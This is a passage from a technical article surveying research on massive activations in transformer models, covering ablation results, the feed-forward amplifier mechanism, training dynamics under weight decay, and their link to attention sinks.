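| Set to mean | 5.47 | 7.86 | 8.59 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B, original | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | 5,729 | 5,526 | 4,759 | 37.50% |
| Set to mean | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.92% |

Setting the massive activations to zero changes only four numbers in LLaMA2-7B. Random guessing would score about 40% on these tests, since three offer two options and two mostly offer four, so both models lost all their ability on them. Setting the same number of median-sized activations to zero had no effect, so editing a few coordinates is not harmful in itself. But this control barely changes the stream, so it does not show what an edit as large as removing the massive activations would do elsewhere.

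Normalisation may explain why the damage is so great. Without its massive activations, the first token's stream shrinks from a norm of about 3,040 to perhaps 20, so the next normalisation step makes the remaining values about 150 times larger than they would otherwise be. Later blocks normally receive nearly the same vector for this token, dominated by two coordinates, but now receive one that resembles that of any other token. Other tokens give the first token much of their attention, so the error spreads to them.

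Sun and colleagues interpret the massive activations as biases, like the constant $b$ in a linear layer $y = Wx + b$. The model needs these values, since its performance collapses when they are set to zero, but replacing them with their means is harmless, so they don't need to vary with the text. They also vary little in practice. Over 100 sequences, the largest value in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, and the second averaged −1,507 with a standard deviation of 83, while the spread of ordinary coordinates is larger than their average.

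Normalisation may remove most of this small variation. Both values have a standard deviation of 5.5% of their mean, as they would if they rose and fell together. In that case, RMSNorm cancels most of the change before it reaches any block, and setting the values to their means barely alters the next block's input. The mean test therefore shows that the model can do without the variation, but it is a small intervention.

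Sun and colleagues also suggest why these constants appear where they do. The first token is the only one that all other tokens can attend to. Delimiters carry little meaning, so the model loses little by overwriting them. The values may appear only after a few layers because the model first needs to process the token's meaning and pass it on to other positions. Sun and colleagues did not test these explanations experimentally.

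Zhao and colleagues, whose earlier work Sun and colleagues cite, found an unusually large LayerNorm weight in LLaMA2-13B and saw performance collapse when they set it to zero. The weight belongs to coordinate 2100, which carries the model's largest massive activation, so the result is further evidence that the model depends on this coordinate.

### Vision transformers and registers

Vision transformers treat small patches of an image as tokens. Sun and colleagues found massive activations in the large CLIP and DINOv2 models, but not in the large MAE model, where one coordinate is large at every token. The massive activations occur in fixed coordinates but at different patches for different images, and they appear later in the network than in language models. In CLIP, setting the two largest values to zero at layer 13, where they first appear, significantly reduced accuracy on the ImageNet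 image-classification test, but setting them to their means hardly changed it. Some newer vision models include registers, extra learned tokens that don't correspond to any part of the image. Darcet and colleagues, who proposed registers, thought that they collect information about the whole image. In the largest DINOv2 model with registers, massive activations occur only in the third of its four registers. Sun and colleagues replaced every register at every layer with its average over 10,000 training images, which removes any information about the current image. ImageNet accuracy stayed within 0.2 percentage points in all four model sizes, for example 86.2% instead of 86.3% in the large model. The registers therefore act as constants, at least for classification.

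### Where removal does little harm

*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the language-model edits on 18 models. The study edited the massive activations at the first layer where they appeared, and computed separate means for the first token and for later tokens. The table shows WikiText perplexity for eleven of the models, with the start marker included.

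| Model | Original | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |
| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 | 30.42 |
| Phi-4 14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |
| Falcon 2 11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 8.05 | 102 | 8.05 |
| Falcon 7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| OLMo 7B | 7.14 | 15,550 | 7.14 |
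| Mistral 7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |

Zeroing massive activations does cause the LLaMA2 models to collapse, but it doesn't have this effect on every model. LLaMA2-7B's perplexity was finite in the later study, so the infinite value in the earlier study was probably a numerical overflow. The effect can't be predicted from a model's family or size. Zeroing hardly affects the 12B version of Gemma 3, but it raises the 4B version's perplexity from 6.88 to 172.

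Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator of which models would be harmed by the removal. They saw only a weak tendency for the worst damage to occur in models where the values jump early, stay flat and drop at the end. In Falcon 2 11B, which loses little, the values rise in several steps. Part of this pattern may come from the method. Owen and colleagues note that OPT and Phi-2 build up massive activations over many layers. In such models, an edit at the first layer where the activation passes the threshold removes only what has been written so far, and later layers can write the rest. A small effect is therefore weaker evidence that the model doesn't use the values than it would be in a model that writes them all at once.

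Including the start marker can change whether and where massive activations appear. Sun and colleagues left it out by default. When they added it, the locations in the LLaMA2 models did not change, but some of Mixtral's massive activations moved to the marker. Owen and colleagues found massive activations in Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B only when the marker was present. In Gemma 2 9B, keeping the marker and zeroing the massive activations raised perplexity from 6.38 to 7.09, while omitting the marker raised it to 123, so the model depends on the marker for more than these activations.

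Without the marker, setting the values to their means also did some harm in Gemma 3, raising the 12B model's perplexity on C4 from 24.9 to 26.8. A single constant for all later tokens describes these models less well than it does LLaMA2.

Some models also have massive activations at tokens outside Sun and colleagues' three groups. In Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Falcon 7B, Owen and colleagues found them at ordinary words such as "polished", "mass" and "cold". OLMo 2 7B had no massive activations. In Gemma 2 2B and the Gemma 3 models, the massive activations kept growing with depth and did not plateau. Owen and colleagues suggest this may be because these models normalise each block's output as well as its input.

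Models don't have to learn massive activations, even though trained models that have them can depend on them. Owen and colleagues trained several versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama-style model. In the standard version, the largest activation was 1,416 and average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 50.3%. In a version that replaced each normalisation step with a scaled tanh function and repeatedly rescaled the weights during training, the largest activation was 45 and accuracy was again 50.3%. Rescaling the weights alone lowered the maximum to 235 and raised accuracy to 52.5%, although that model still met the definition of having massive activations.

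### Newer models

In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested 24 checkpoints on the same 5,000 texts, about 19.5 million tokens. Most of the checkpoints came from the Qwen2.5 to Qwen3.5 and Gemma 2 and 3 families. Twenty of the 24 met a modified definition of massive activations, which compares each value with the median of its own token's coordinates instead of the median of the whole hidden state. The table shows some of the results at the layer they chose for the test.

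| Model | Largest value | Median at that token | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 696,320 | 31.2 | 22,300 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 43,008 | 5.94 | 7,200 |
| Qwen3 32B | 35,328 | 12.4 | 2,800 |
| Ling-mini, after 20 trillion tokens | 10,240 | 1.32 | 7,800 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 7,968 | 13.9 | 570 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 1,512 | 0.58 | 2,600 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 956 | 3.42 | 280 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 122 | 2.20 | 55 |

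Qwen2.5 1.5B fails only because of the changed median. Chen and colleagues also report that the top 10% of magnitudes begins at 1.37. This is below the peak token's own median, so the figure must cover other tokens too. The median of the whole hidden state is therefore below 1.37, which makes the value of 7,968 more than 5,800 times the median and easily meets the original definition.

The count of 20 has a weakness in the other direction. Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3.5 27B both pass, but their largest values are only 59 and 742 times the median of their tokens, respectively, so they must pass because of a smaller value at some other token. The three smaller Qwen3.5 values in the census, at 0.8B, 9B and 35B-A3B, clearly fail because they are modest in size and at most a few hundred times the median.

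Within a family, larger models usually have larger peaks, but the differences between families are much greater. The common 16-bit floating-point format can only store numbers up to about 65,500, and Gemma 3 27B's peak is more than ten times that. Owen and colleagues therefore had to run the Gemma 3 models in 32-bit precision. Recording activations from such a model in 16 bits can produce infinite values in place of the massive activations.

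Two mixture-of-experts models had peaks 14 and 23 times lower than dense models of similar size from the same family, though Chen and colleagues caution that two pairs cannot show that the architecture is the cause. Training appears to matter less. Ling-mini's peak grew from 7,648 to 10,240 between 5 and 20 trillion training tokens. Instruction tuning left the peaks of the 1.5B and 7B Qwen2.5 models almost unchanged and lowered that of the 32B model by about 30%, mainly through changes in the late layers.

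The values can still act as constants in newer models. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* tested Qwen3 4B, which has no start marker, on several kinds of task and on texts from about 10 to more than 1,000 tokens long. The first token's massive activations always appeared at the same layer, and that token's residual stream pointed in nearly the same direction for every input. Masking the largest coordinates at that token cut accuracy from 80.3% to 49.2% on PIQA, a two-option test of everyday physical reasoning, and from 86.7% to 29.1% on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. Both results are close to guessing. The masking covered more coordinates than the edits in the LLaMA2 experiments, so the massive activations alone may not have caused the drop.

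It is still unclear why training produces these values. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) argue that massive activations push a model's internal vectors away from the boundaries where its nonlinear functions change behaviour, so that the model responds more simply to small changes in its input. They found that the growth of massive activations during pre-training closely tracked the model's accuracy under adversarial perturbations of its token embeddings. This evidence is correlational, and it is compatible with the bias interpretation, since a large constant could also have this effect.

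## How a network produces a massive activation

In LLaMA2-7B, the first token's massive activations appear abruptly in layer 2, always at the same two coordinates and in nearly the same ratio. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Shangwen Sun and colleagues traced this jump to the weights of one feed-forward block and explained why the first token triggers it.

### The blocks that add and cancel the values

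Sun and colleagues recorded the residual stream after every block and what each block added to it. In each model, one or two early blocks add extreme values to a few coordinates of a few tokens. The middle blocks also add to these coordinates, but their values are usually 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Near the end, one or more blocks add values of about the same size as the early blocks' values, with the opposite sign.

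The table numbers the blocks in order, two per layer, so odd-numbered blocks are attention blocks and even-numbered blocks are feed-forward blocks. Block 4, for example, is the feed-forward block of layer 2.

| Model | Blocks | Blocks that add the values | Blocks that cancel them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64 | 4 | 62 |
| Llama 2 13B | 80 | 8 | 78, 79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56 | 8, 10 | 54, 55 |
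| Qwen2.5 14B | 96 | 10 | 90, 92, 94, 95 |
| Qwen3 8B | 72 | 14 | 70, 72 |
| Qwen3 14B | 80 | 14 | 79 |

Only feed-forward blocks add the massive values, but four of the six models partly or wholly cancel them in an attention block. An attention block can do this at the first token, where it acts as one fixed matrix on a nearly constant input. In Llama 3 8B, only the last of the 64 blocks cancels them, so the massive activations survive until the end of the final layer.

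### The feed-forward block as a quadratic amplifier

Llama and Qwen models use a feed-forward block called SwiGLU, which has three weight matrices:

$$F(\tilde h) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\tilde h)\odot (W_{\text{up}}\tilde h)\big), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(x) = \frac{x}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $\tilde h$ is the normalised stream, which has norm exactly $\sqrt d$ if the gain is counted as part of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$. Each neuron $i$ computes the dot products of $\tilde h$ with row $g_i$ of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and row $u_i$ of $W_{\text{up}}$. It applies SiLU to the first, multiplies the result by the second, and adds column $i$ of $W_{\text{down}}$, scaled by this product, to the stream.

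SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones to almost nothing. For example, it turns 5 into 4.97 and −5 into −0.03. Sun and colleagues ran 1,024 sentences through Llama 2 7B and compared the gate values before and after SiLU. For tokens with massive activations, the vector of gate values kept nearly the same direction and length. For these tokens, SiLU can therefore drop out of the formula, and coordinate $k$ of the output becomes

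$$F(\tilde h)_k \approx \sum_i W_{ki}\,(g_i\cdot\tilde h)(u_i\cdot\tilde h) = \tilde h^\top U_k\,\tilde h, \qquad U_k = \sum_i W_{ki}\, g_i u_i^\top$$

where $W_{ki}$ is the entry of $W_{\text{down}}$ that connects neuron $i$ to coordinate $k$. Every term multiplies two readings of the same vector, so the output is quadratic in $\tilde h$.

Replacing $U_k$ with its symmetric part, $S_k = \tfrac12(U_k + U_k^\top)$, does not change the result, because the remaining part contributes zero for any vector. A symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues $\lambda_{k,m}$ and perpendicular unit eigenvectors $s_{k,m}$, so

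$$\tilde h^\top S_k\,\tilde h = \sum_m \lambda_{k,m}\,(s_{k,m}\cdot\tilde h)^2$$

In Llama 2 7B, Sun and colleagues found that for coordinates with massive activations, one eigenvalue is orders of magnitude larger than the others. Other coordinates have no such outlier. Keeping only the largest eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ and its eigenvector $s$, and writing $\theta$ for the angle between $s$ and $\tilde h$, gives $s\cdot\tilde h = \sqrt d\cos\theta$ and therefore

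$$F(\tilde h)_k \approx \lambda_k\, d\cos^2\theta$$

In the March 2026 preprint, the last line of this derivation appears as $\lambda\sqrt d\cos\theta$, which seems to have lost its square.

The factor of $d$ lets the block produce very large outputs. At width 4,096, with illustrative values of $\lambda_k = 1$ and $\cos\theta = 0.8$, the output is about 2,620, the size of the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B. For a stream in a random direction, $\cos^2\theta$ averages $1/d$, so the output averages only 1. If the block read the stream once instead of twice, its output would be $\lambda_k\sqrt d\cos\theta$, and $\lambda_k$ would have to be about 51 to reach 2,620 with the same $\cos\theta$.

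The formula holds for only one sign of $\tilde h$. It gives the same output for $\tilde h$ and $-\tilde h$, but reversing the stream makes the large positive gate values negative, and SiLU then brings the neurons' output close to zero.

To locate these amplifiers, Sun and colleagues computed the Frobenius norm of $U_k$ for every coordinate in every feed-forward block of Llama 2 7B. Only the coordinates with massive activations have exceptionally large norms, and only in the blocks that add or cancel those activations. In Llama 3 8B, the coordinates with exceptionally large norms are 788, 1384 and 4062, which are also the coordinates of that model's massive activations.

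### Why the coordinates rise together

The affected coordinates in a model share nearly the same dominant eigenvector. A token that points along $s$ therefore sets them all off at once, and the ratio between any two of them is

$$\frac{F(\tilde h)_k}{F(\tilde h)_l} \approx \frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_l}$$

The angle cancels, so the ratio depends only on the weights. This explains why LLaMA2-7B's two pairs of massive activations, one at the first token and the other probably at a full stop, have nearly the same ratio. The full stop's pair is about 3.3 times smaller, so $\cos^2\theta$ for its stream is smaller by the same factor. If the first token's cosine were 0.8, the full stop's would be about 0.44.

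The same formula explains why the two values vary by the same percentage across texts. A variation of about 2.8% in $\cos\theta$ would produce the measured 5.5%.

A single neuron can produce the shared eigenvector. Suppose neuron $i$ supplies nearly all of $U_k$. The two nonzero eigenvalues of $S_k$ are then

$$\frac{W_{ki}}{2}\big(g_i\cdot u_i \pm \|g_i\|\|u_i\|\big)$$

If $g_i$ and $u_i$ point the same way, one of these eigenvalues is zero and the other is $W_{ki}\|g_i\|\|u_i\|$, with an eigenvector along $g_i$. If they are at right angles, the two eigenvalues are equal in size with opposite signs. Sun and colleagues found that the affected coordinates have unusually large entries in $W_{\text{down}}$ and that the matching rows $g_i$ and $u_i$ are nearly parallel. Every coordinate that such a neuron writes to has the same eigenvector, and the entries $W_{ki}$ set the ratios between the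 coordinates.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, identified one such neuron in Llama 2 7B, neuron 7890 in the second layer's feed-forward block. Its gate and up rows are exceptionally large. Most of its output weights are close to zero, but a few are large, including the one for coordinate 2533, which carries a massive activation. The first token's residual stream aligns strongly with the gate row, while later tokens barely activate the neuron.

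### Massive weights and super weights

Earlier researchers had found these weights in other ways. According to Sun and colleagues, Oh and colleagues described "massive weights" that are closely tied to massive activations, and model performance collapses when these weights change. Yu and colleagues described "super weights", which are strongly aligned with each other and can induce massive activations. The quadratic form suggests why a few weights could matter so much. When one neuron dominates, $\lambda_k$ is proportional to $W_{ki}$, so setting that entry to zero would remove most of the massive activation at coordinate $k$. Zeroing massive activations directly makes LLaMA2-7B collapse.

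*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reports related measurements in a much smaller model, Qwen2.5 0.5B Instruct. Over 100 random prompts, the activations at the positions of super weights averaged 5 to 10 times the typical magnitude in most of the 24 layers, but 41, 52 and 50 times in layers 2, 3 and 21. Larger Qwen models also add their massive activations near the start and cancel them near the end, but these measurements don't show that layer 21 writes values of the opposite sign.

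### Why the first token triggers the amplifier

Because the first token attends only to itself, its attention write is one fixed matrix applied to its normalised stream:

$$F_{\text{attn}}(\tilde h) = \Big(\sum_{j} W_O^{(j)\top} W_V^{(j)\top}\Big)\tilde h$$

where $W_V^{(j)}$ and $W_O^{(j)}$ are the value and output matrices of head $j$. In Llama 2 7B, the first two attention blocks both act on the first token in this way before its stream reaches the amplifier in block 4. Sun and colleagues argue that this fixed matrix steers almost any first token towards the direction $s$.

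One test placed every item in the vocabulary at the first position in seven models. The first token receives no information from other tokens, so its stream depends only on which token it is, and the test covers every possible first token. The share of items that produced massive activations was 99.65% in both Llama 2 models (31,887 of 32,000 items in the 7B model), 99.77% in Llama 3 8B, 98.4% in both Qwen2.5 models and 99.93% in both Qwen3 models. Most of the exceptions were rare characters from scripts with little training text, and their embeddings had barely moved from their random starting values. Items that produced massive activations at the first position rarely did so at later positions.

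Li and colleagues offer a different explanation of what makes the first token special. A later token's head averages several value vectors, which tends to cancel their differences. If the value vectors are independent and each coordinate has variance $\sigma^2$, the output of a head with attention shares $a_1, a_2, \ldots$ has variance

$$\sigma^2\sum_j a_j^2$$

The first token puts all its attention on itself, so the variance of its output stays at $\sigma^2$. A token that spreads its attention evenly over ten tokens has an output variance of $0.1\sigma^2$, so its standard deviation is about a third as large.

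To measure this, Li and colleagues fed random tokens to Llama 2 7B and computed how much each coordinate of the second layer's averaged values varied between sequences. The variation was much larger at the first position than at any later one. They used random tokens because a fixed start marker would give the same output in every sequence.

Two experiments tested whether this difference matters. In the first, Li and colleagues blocked the eleventh token from attending to anything before it, leaving all other tokens free to attend as usual. The token then became an attention sink. In the second, they left the mask alone but changed the same token's averaged output $o$ to

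$$o' = \mu + c\,(o - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average output over random tokens. Increasing $c$ also turned the token into a sink. Multiplying the whole output by $c$ did not, so a longer write is not enough. Both experiments measured the attention that the token received, so they provide only indirect evidence about massive activations.

The variance account doesn't explain why nearly every vocabulary item triggers the same amplifier. If first tokens merely varied more, their streams would deviate from the average in many directions, and about half would lie on the side of $s$ where SiLU closes the gate. Something in the trained weights must push these varied streams in the same direction, and the fixed matrix that Sun and colleagues describe can do this. Li and colleagues also found some evidence of a learned bias. The output matrix of the second layer's attention block tends to give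 larger weights to the coordinates where the first token varies most (average rank correlation 0.32).

In both accounts, the first tokens' streams differ from one another until they reach the amplifier. Sun and colleagues found that the streams of tokens with massive activations varied in direction before the block that adds them and were almost identical afterwards, with cosine similarities close to 1.

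### Full stops, line breaks and repeated words

Sun and colleagues found that early attention heads treat full stops and line breaks almost as if they were alone in the sequence. The embeddings of these tokens point in nearly the same direction as the learned gain of the normalisation step, so they have unusually large norms after it. With the gain $(1, 2, 0.5, 1)$, for example, a vector in the direction of the gain has norm 3.4 after RMSNorm, compared with 2.19 for $(9, 3, 3, 1)$.

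A token's query and key are both computed from this longer vector, so a token that is 1.5 times as long after normalisation has an attention score with itself that is 2.25 times as large, if its direction stays the same. In many heads, a full stop then attends mostly to itself, whatever came before it. The attention output at the full stop is therefore close to the fixed matrix applied to its own stream, which steers the stream towards $s$, as for a first token.

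Sun and colleagues support this account with measurements of self-attention, but they didn't separately intervene on full stops. Li and colleagues made the eleventh token attend only to itself, and their experiment supports the last step by showing that an arbitrary token can take on the role of the first. The account doesn't explain why LLaMA2-7B has massive activations at only the first full stop or line break. Later ones have the same embedding and should also attend mostly to themselves.

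Yona and colleagues found that a long run of one repeated token produces massive activations through the same kind of neuron, and Li and colleagues connect this finding to their own account. Attention takes a weighted average of value vectors, which leaves identical vectors unchanged, so repetition removes the difference between the first token and later ones. In a Llama model, rotary position embeddings change only queries and keys, so value vectors contain no position information. If a text consisted of one token repeated with no start marker, every position would therefore have the same residual stream as the first at every layer, and all of them would have massive activations.

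### One layer, two layers or a slow build-up

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* gives one layer for each model's jump. For Qwen3 8B, that layer matches the block indices above. For Qwen2.5 7B, it matches only block 8, while Sun and colleagues also list block 10, which is in the next layer. The papers may be using different definitions, since layers other than the one with the largest jump can also write extreme values.

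The study also shows how normalisation contributes. In Qwen3 4B, the normalisation before each feed-forward block lengthens all token vectors by similar amounts until layer 7. At layer 7, the first token's vector becomes much longer than the others because its stream lies mostly in coordinates with large gains. The amplifier's output grows with the square of its input length, so doubling the length would quadruple the output.

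To separate the two contributions, the researchers removed each part of that layer in turn. Without the normalisation step, massive activations still appeared but were much smaller. Without the feed-forward block, the norm of the first token's residual stream still grew large in the middle layers, but the growth faded in deeper ones. This suggests that other blocks can also increase this norm to some extent, which fits poorly with the idea that a single layer is responsible.

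Some models, such as Phi-2, OPT and Falcon 2 11B, show no single jump. Owen and colleagues class all three among models without gated feed-forward blocks like SwiGLU, so these models lack the product of two readings that makes the amplifier quadratic. But the lack of a gate doesn't fully explain the missing jump, because Falcon 7B has no gate either and its values rise fairly abruptly.

Sun and colleagues tested the role of the feed-forward block by training 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models on 100 billion tokens. The largest activation was 3,818 with SwiGLU blocks and 3,369 with ungated two-layer GeLU blocks, at the same perplexity. It fell to 688 with a single linear layer in place of each feed-forward block, and to 637 with additional attention blocks in their place. These last two versions could only accumulate large values over several layers. Massive activations therefore don't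 require a quadratic amplifier, but producing them in one step seems to require a nonlinear feed-forward block.

### How they emerge during training

The coordinates that carry massive activations depend on the random seed. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, compared three training runs of Pythia 410M that differed only in their seed. The three largest coordinates at the sink token were 357, 130 and 966 in one run, 110, 345 and 27 in another, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. The layer where the values first appeared also differed between runs. This dependence on the seed makes it more likely that Mixtral started from Mistral 7B's weights, since two independent runs would rarely produce massive activations at the same coordinate.

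The coordinates that carry massive activations are settled early in training. In one Pythia 410M run, the three coordinates that finished largest were already the top three by about step 4,000 of 143,000. In a 51-million-parameter model that McClendon and colleagues trained themselves, the largest coordinate was first 221, then 308, and then 207 from about step 5,000 onward.

The top three coordinates' share of the token's squared norm then rose from 55% at step 16,000 of the Pythia run to 99% by the end. The other large coordinates shrank at different times, but the ones that stayed large grew by about 2.9 times as much as the others lost, so the values did not simply move from one coordinate to another. McClendon and colleagues could not find what determines which coordinates stay large.

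An earlier paper by some of the same researchers fitted the ratio $r$ between the largest coordinate and the median coordinate at training step $t$ with the formula

$$r(t) = A\,e^{-\kappa x}\log x + K, \qquad x = \tau t + t_0$$

Across 188 layers of Pythia models, the fit's average $R^2$ was 0.984. The fitted curve rises while the logarithm dominates, peaks where $\kappa x\log x = 1$, and then falls as the exponential dominates. Because the curve has five free parameters, a good fit is weak evidence about the cause. The ratio of the largest value to the median can also be misleading, because the median changes during training too. In one layer of the 51-million-parameter model, the ratio climbed steadily to about 400 over 40,000 steps, although the largest value peaked near step 20,000 and then declined.

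The optimiser helps keep these coordinates large. In work that McClendon and colleagues cite, Elhage and two colleagues traced the special role of individual coordinates to the Adam optimiser, which divides each weight's gradient by its typical size. Its successor AdamW does the same, so small but persistent gradients produce full-sized updates. In Pythia 410M, the raw gradients pushed the weights that write to the large coordinates outwards at a rate of about 0.0001, far below the 0.01 needed to offset weight decay. After this division, the push exceeded the decay.

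Large values at the sink token may also help training by shrinking the gradients that reach it. To test whether training maintains these values, McClendon and colleagues zeroed the weights that write to the largest coordinate in the 51-million-parameter model. Continued training rebuilt the coordinate, and when they doubled the weights instead, training brought it back down. They suggest that a model would rebuild the sink elsewhere if a coordinate were suppressed, but the evidence they cite comes from comparing separate runs with different seeds. They did not block a single model's chosen coordinates and check whether the large values reappeared in others.

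### What weight decay does

The life-cycle paper's experiments show that weight decay limits growth, although the paper's subtitle contains the phrase "weight-decay-driven growth". McClendon and colleagues resumed training of the 51-million-parameter model from a checkpoint near the peak, with and without weight decay. The median coordinate size at the sink token kept rising without weight decay, but with it the median fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% with a falling one. The largest activation was noisier and levelled off at a constant learning rate instead of declining.

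They explain the peak with a balance between two forces. Let $w$ be the weights that write to the massive coordinate, $m$ the size of the activation and $\omega$ the weight decay coefficient. At each step, AdamW changes the weights by

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,(\tilde g + \omega w)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\tilde g$ is the rescaled gradient. The weights stop growing when the outward push of $\tilde g$ along $w$ equals the inward pull $\omega\|w\|$. If the push weakens as $c/m$, with $c$ a constant, and $\|w\|$ is proportional to $m$, the balance requires $m^2$ to be proportional to $1/\omega$, so

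$$m_{\text{peak}} \propto \omega^{-1/2}$$

Quadrupling weight decay should therefore halve the peak. In runs with coefficients of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the measured peak scaled as the coefficient to the power of about −0.51, and it came earlier with stronger decay. But McClendon and colleagues chose the form $c/m$ to match this exponent, so the agreement doesn't independently test the model.

The balance explains the peak but not the decline after it. With a coefficient of 0.1, the activation fell from about 45 to 37 while the norm of its weights rose from 10.8 to 11.5, so the activation per unit of weight norm fell from 4.2 to 3.2. McClendon and colleagues could not establish why. Both activation values are below 100, the threshold in the usual definition of a massive activation. McClendon and colleagues avoid this threshold because smaller models show the same pattern at lower values.

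Weight decay had a similar effect in the 7-billion-parameter models, whose activations are about 80 times as large. Sun and colleagues changed one part of the training recipe at a time, as the table shows.

| Change to the recipe | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None (weight decay 0.1, 100 billion tokens) | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| No weight decay | 12,275 | 10.4 |
| One quarter of the learning rate | 1,447 | 11.8 |
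| Four times the learning rate | 2,723 | 10.2 |
| Learning rate never lowered | 2,870 | 10.7 |
| Adam's average of squared gradients made much longer ($\beta_2 = 0.999$) | 1,855 | 10.7 |
| 200 billion tokens | 1,848 | 9.5 |

Turning off weight decay made the largest activation 3.2 times as large and the model slightly worse. The two studies therefore agree that weight decay limits the size of massive activations. The square-root law can't predict the size of this effect, because it gives an infinite peak at zero decay, which a finite training run can't reach. If the law held at this scale, a 3.2-fold increase would correspond to reducing the decay coefficient about tenfold, from 0.1 to 0.01.

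The largest activation at the end of the 200-billion-token run was half that of the 100-billion-token run, which would fit a rise followed by a decline. But this is only one comparison, and Sun and colleagues report no spread across seeds. Ling-mini's largest activation was still growing between 5 and 20 trillion tokens, so larger models don't all follow the same curve.

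## Attention sinks and their link to massive activations

In most language models, the tokens that carry massive activations are also attention sinks, meaning they receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. Researchers described this pattern as early as 2019 under names such as "null attention", according to *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025). Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) introduced the current name in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, after encountering the pattern while trying to run models on texts of unlimited length.

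A model that generates text stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. Keeping only the most recent ones saves memory, but Xiao and colleagues found that the model breaks down as soon as it discards the first tokens' keys and values. The table shows the perplexity of Llama 2 13B on a 65,000-token book.

| Stored keys and values | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Last 1,024 tokens | 5,158 |
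| First 4 and last 1,020 tokens | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks instead of the first 4 tokens, and last 1,020 tokens | 5.60 |

The model needs some tokens at the start of the text, but their content hardly matters. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to softmax, which makes each head's attention weights sum to one. Every later token can attend to the first tokens, so training can easily turn them into sinks. Without the sinks, their share of attention shifts to ordinary tokens, and the head mixes in content that would normally get little weight.

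Models learn from their training data to put the attention sink at the first token. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) showed this in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* by training small Llama-style models with about 60 million parameters. When they replaced the first two tokens of every training text with random ones, the sink moved to the second token. When they put the same token in the second or third position of every text, the sink moved to that position.

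### The sink ratio

Gu and colleagues also proposed the usual way to count sinks. For each head, they average the attention share $A_{t,1}$ that token $t$ gives to the first token, over a text of $T$ tokens:

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_{t,1}$$

A head has a sink if $\alpha$ is above 0.3, and the sink ratio is the percentage of the model's heads that have one. Gu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose the threshold. If every token spread its attention equally over itself and all earlier tokens, $\alpha$ would be about 0.07 for the 64-token texts they used, well below the threshold. The ratio tends to fall as texts get longer, so only ratios for the same length are comparable.

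| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77.0% | 70.3% | 62.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 97.5% | 75.2% | 0% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.5% | 90.1% | 0% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.0% | 91.2% | 0% |

The last column shows that a massive activation attracts attention only when it differs from the activations at other positions. In Mistral and Llama models, every position in a repeated text has the same massive activations, so no position stands out. GPT-2 adds a different learned vector at each position, which keeps its first token distinct.

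Attention sinks occur even in models as small as Pythia 14M. Instruction tuning changes the sink ratio little in most models (92.5% before and 92.9% after in LLaMA2-7B), so the sinks come from pre-training.

### From a massive activation to a fixed key

Normalisation links attention sinks to massive activations. In LLaMA2-7B, RMSNorm rescales every stream to norm 64 before applying the gain. The first token's norm is about 3,044, nearly all from two massive activations, so RMSNorm multiplies each of its coordinates by $64/3{,}044 \approx 0.021$. The first full stop or line break, which probably carries the smaller pair of massive activations, 802 and 477, has a norm of about 933, so its factor is 0.069.

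| Token | Stage | Largest | Second | Typical coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | Before RMSNorm | 2,622 | 1,547 | 0.2 |
| First token | After RMSNorm | 55 | 33 | 0.004 |
| Full stop or line break | Before RMSNorm | 802 | 477 | 0.2 |
| Full stop or line break | After RMSNorm | 55 | 33 | 0.014 |

The two normalised vectors are nearly identical, although one stream has more than three times the norm of the other. Both are sparse, with two large coordinates and 4,094 small ones. In an ordinary token, whose norm is about 19, normalisation turns a coordinate of 0.2 into about 0.7, which is 160 times what it would become in the first token.

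Shangwen Sun and colleagues followed this sparse vector into the attention heads. With only two large coordinates, $a$ and $b$, the key that a head computes from it is approximately

$$k^* \approx \tilde h_a\, w_a + \tilde h_b\, w_b$$

where $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the corresponding rows of the head's key matrix $W_K$. The rows are fixed after training and the two coordinates barely vary, so the head computes nearly the same key for every text. The keys of ordinary tokens spread over many more directions.

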